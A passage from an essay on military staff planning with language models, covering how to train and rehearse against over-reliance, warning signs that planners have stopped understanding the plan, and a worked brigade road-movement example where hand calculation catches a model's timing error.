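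Instructors could deliberately make the model fail in training, where failure is harmless. They could give it an order that contradicts its own annex, remove the engineers' report, or describe an enemy tactic that appeared last month. Planners would predict whether the model's answer will be sound, then learn immediately whether it was. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend the general idea of making the model fail in training, an opinion informed by their exercises. Immediate feedback is worth including because, together with pay, it helped people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment correct more of the chatbot's errors. The training takes about half a day. The staff has to repeat it for each new model, or officers will distrust the tool for faults it no longer has and overlook its current ones.

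The captains also advise brigades to find out which tools work over a poor connection and to rehearse planning without them. An exercise controller could do this by switching the tools off without warning. Randomised trials have shown that people do worse just after unexpectedly losing an AI, but none has shown that rehearsals prevent this, or how often a staff would need them. Such a rehearsal slows the exercise and probably makes that day's plan worse.

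### Signs that the staff should stop

Wilcox and Metcalf's rule, to stop when the tool erodes understanding, comes without a list of symptoms, because they distrust step-by-step checklists while the technology changes so fast. But signs that concern the planner should stay valid when the model changes. A colleague could watch for these:

1. She can't state the plan's main assumption without opening the draft.
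2. She can't say what fact or event would change the recommendation.
3. She answers "why?" by reading out the draft or asking the model.
4. She can't estimate an important figure to within a reasonable margin.
5. Every course of action on the table is a variation on the model's first one.
6. The staff's last several changes to the draft affected only its wording.

The first four signs concern one person's grasp of the plan, and the last two suggest that a whole team has stopped thinking for itself. None is conclusive, since a tired officer can forget an assumption she understood an hour ago, and a staff may leave a draft alone because it is good. A false alarm does little harm if the response is proportionate. After one sign, the planner could close the tool and redo only the part she couldn't explain, for instance by drawing the route and timings on a map. If several signs appear together,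 the team should go back to its own problem statement and work forward without the model. The team can use the model again once the planner has explained the redone part to someone else.

Researchers haven't tested whether these signs predict anything. A staff college could score planners on them the night before a wargame, move the enemy's reserve the next morning, and see whether the planners who showed the most signs adapted worst.

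### A brigade moves to the river

Suppose one of the division's brigades has to drive 120 kilometres to an assembly area behind the river. Division wants all 300 vehicles there by 0200. Darkness falls at 2000, and the brigade commander wants to avoid moving in daylight. The column averages 24 kilometres an hour, including halts, with 100 metres from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. A captain leads the planning, and the work divides like this:

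| Step | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | State the problem and list assumptions | Planners, with the tool closed |
| Mission analysis | List tasks, deadlines and limits, with paragraph numbers | Language model |
| Mission analysis | Compare the two lists against the order | Planners |
| Mission analysis | Work out the movement time | Captain by hand, then a spreadsheet |
| COA development | Devise the options | Planners at the map |
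| COA development | Look for ways each option could fail | Language model, with planners judging its objections |
| COA development | Recalculate the times | Spreadsheet |
| COA development | Write up the options and timelines | Language model |
| COA development | Check the write-up | A named officer for each product |
| COA development | Explain the plan without the draft | Captain |

The captain writes that the brigade's last vehicle must arrive by 0200. She assumes that the drivers can maintain 24 kilometres an hour in the dark. She also notes that the brigade must refuel before it crosses, which the order doesn't mention. The model's list omits the refuelling but includes an annex line she missed, which reserves the road for the bridging column until 1945. She opens the annex and confirms it. Each list supplied something the other lacked, which could not have happened if she had started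 from the model's.

Then she does the sum:

- length of the column: 300 × 100 m = 30 km
- first vehicle's journey: 120 ÷ 24 = 5 hours
- time for the column to pass a point: 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25 hours, or 1 hour 15 minutes
- last vehicle arrives after: 6 hours 15 minutes

If the brigade leaves at 2000, its first vehicle arrives at 0100 and its last at 0215, a quarter of an hour late.

Suppose a colleague had asked the model for a movement paragraph at the start. In the draft, the brigade departs at 2000 and is complete in the assembly area by 0100, which leaves an hour for final preparations. The distance and speed are correct, so an officer who checks 120 ÷ 24 will get five hours and approve it. But five hours is the travel time for a single vehicle, and the column is 30 kilometres long. The captain spots the mistake without a computer because she knows that the column needs 75 minutes to pass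 any point. If the first vehicle arrives at 0100, the last arrives at 0215, after the deadline.

In COA development, the planners look for ways to recover the time. The brigade could leave at 1945, as soon as the road is free. It could also use a second road, which is 132 kilometres long. If half the vehicles take each road, the last one on the longer road arrives at about 0208, which is still late. But if only 100 vehicles take the longer road, the last of them arrives at 0155, and the last of the 200 on the shorter road arrives at 0150.

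The captain asks the model how these options could fail. It gives several weak objections and a useful one. Convoys usually travel in groups with extra time between them, and her calculation leaves out these gaps. The movement officer tells her the brigade travels in groups of 50 vehicles, five minutes apart, and the captain adds this to the spreadsheet.

| Option | Last vehicle, no gaps | Last vehicle, with gaps |
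|---|---|---|
| One road, leaving at 1945 | 0200 | 0225 |
| Two roads, 150 vehicles on each, leaving at 2000 | 0208 | 0218 |
| Two roads, 200 on the shorter and 100 on the longer, leaving at 2000 | 0155 | 0205 |

None of the three options meets the deadline with gaps, but the last would if the brigade left ten minutes earlier, and the final vehicle would arrive at 0155. The brigade would then spend ten minutes on the road in daylight and have to control traffic on two routes. Alternatively, the commander could keep the brigade together on one road and ask division for another 25 minutes. The commander has to choose between these risks, so the captain presents both.

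She can do so without the draft. The main assumption is the speed. At 20 kilometres an hour, the last vehicle in the two-road plan would arrive at 0305, more than an hour late, so a report of rain or a damaged road would make her reconsider. An officer who had only edited the model's paragraph would probably have told the commander that he had an hour to spare.

### When hours are short

This checking may use up the time the tool saved. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes experts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, who said that a person can check a draft in much less time than it takes to write one. That is true of typing mistakes and unit names, but less so of a movement plan, where the captain could judge the draft only because she had already done part of the work.

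The times below are rough guesses for a staff with ten hours to plan, and the last column lists suggestions for a staff with only two.

| Practice | Basis | Cost | With two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the problem first | Experiment, but reversed under time pressure | 30 min | Five minutes, while the model reads the order |
| Ask for objections | Observation, with indirect experimental support | 20 min | Ask once, about the chosen plan |
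| Compare at checkpoints | Opinion drawn from an exercise | 30 min | Drop |
| Trace facts to sources | Observation, with experiments on ease of checking | 30 min | Only facts that could wreck the plan |
| Calculate with software | Observation and arithmetic | 10 min | Keep |
| Explain without the tool | Opinion, with an experiment on assumptions | 10 min | Keep |
| Break the model | Opinion informed by exercises | Training time | Do it beforehand |
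| Rehearse without the tool | Opinion, with trials on sudden loss | Training time | Do it beforehand |

The six practices used during planning take a little over two hours in total. If the tool saves five hours, the staff still gains nearly three. If it saves only one, the objection is correct, and the staff would do better to plan by hand or use the tool only for formatting. Part of the two hours isn't extra time, because a staff working without AI would also have to frame the problem and calculate the move. Denzel goes further and argues that faster drafting should make staffs slow down, because finding the point where the commander has to choose takes time.

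Framing is the hardest practice to keep. In Zhi and colleagues' ten-minute condition, people who had to wait for the chatbot did worst, and 38 per cent of them said they often couldn't make good use of it once they had it. People in a pilot without a time limit took about 20 minutes on a similar task, so ten minutes was roughly half of what they needed. If the same proportion held for staffs, which nobody has shown, a brigade that normally plans for 20 hours should let the model start reading immediately when it has ten hours or less. Unlike a person working alone, a staff can have one officer run the tool while the planner sketches her options at the map.

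The calculation and the explanation are worth keeping even in the worst case, because together they take 20 minutes and would have exposed the false hour in the movement draft. If the captain can't explain the plan and has no time to understand it better, she can still simplify it. Using one road and asking division for 25 more minutes may be a weaker plan than two carefully balanced columns, but she could adjust it herself at midnight when a truck breaks down.
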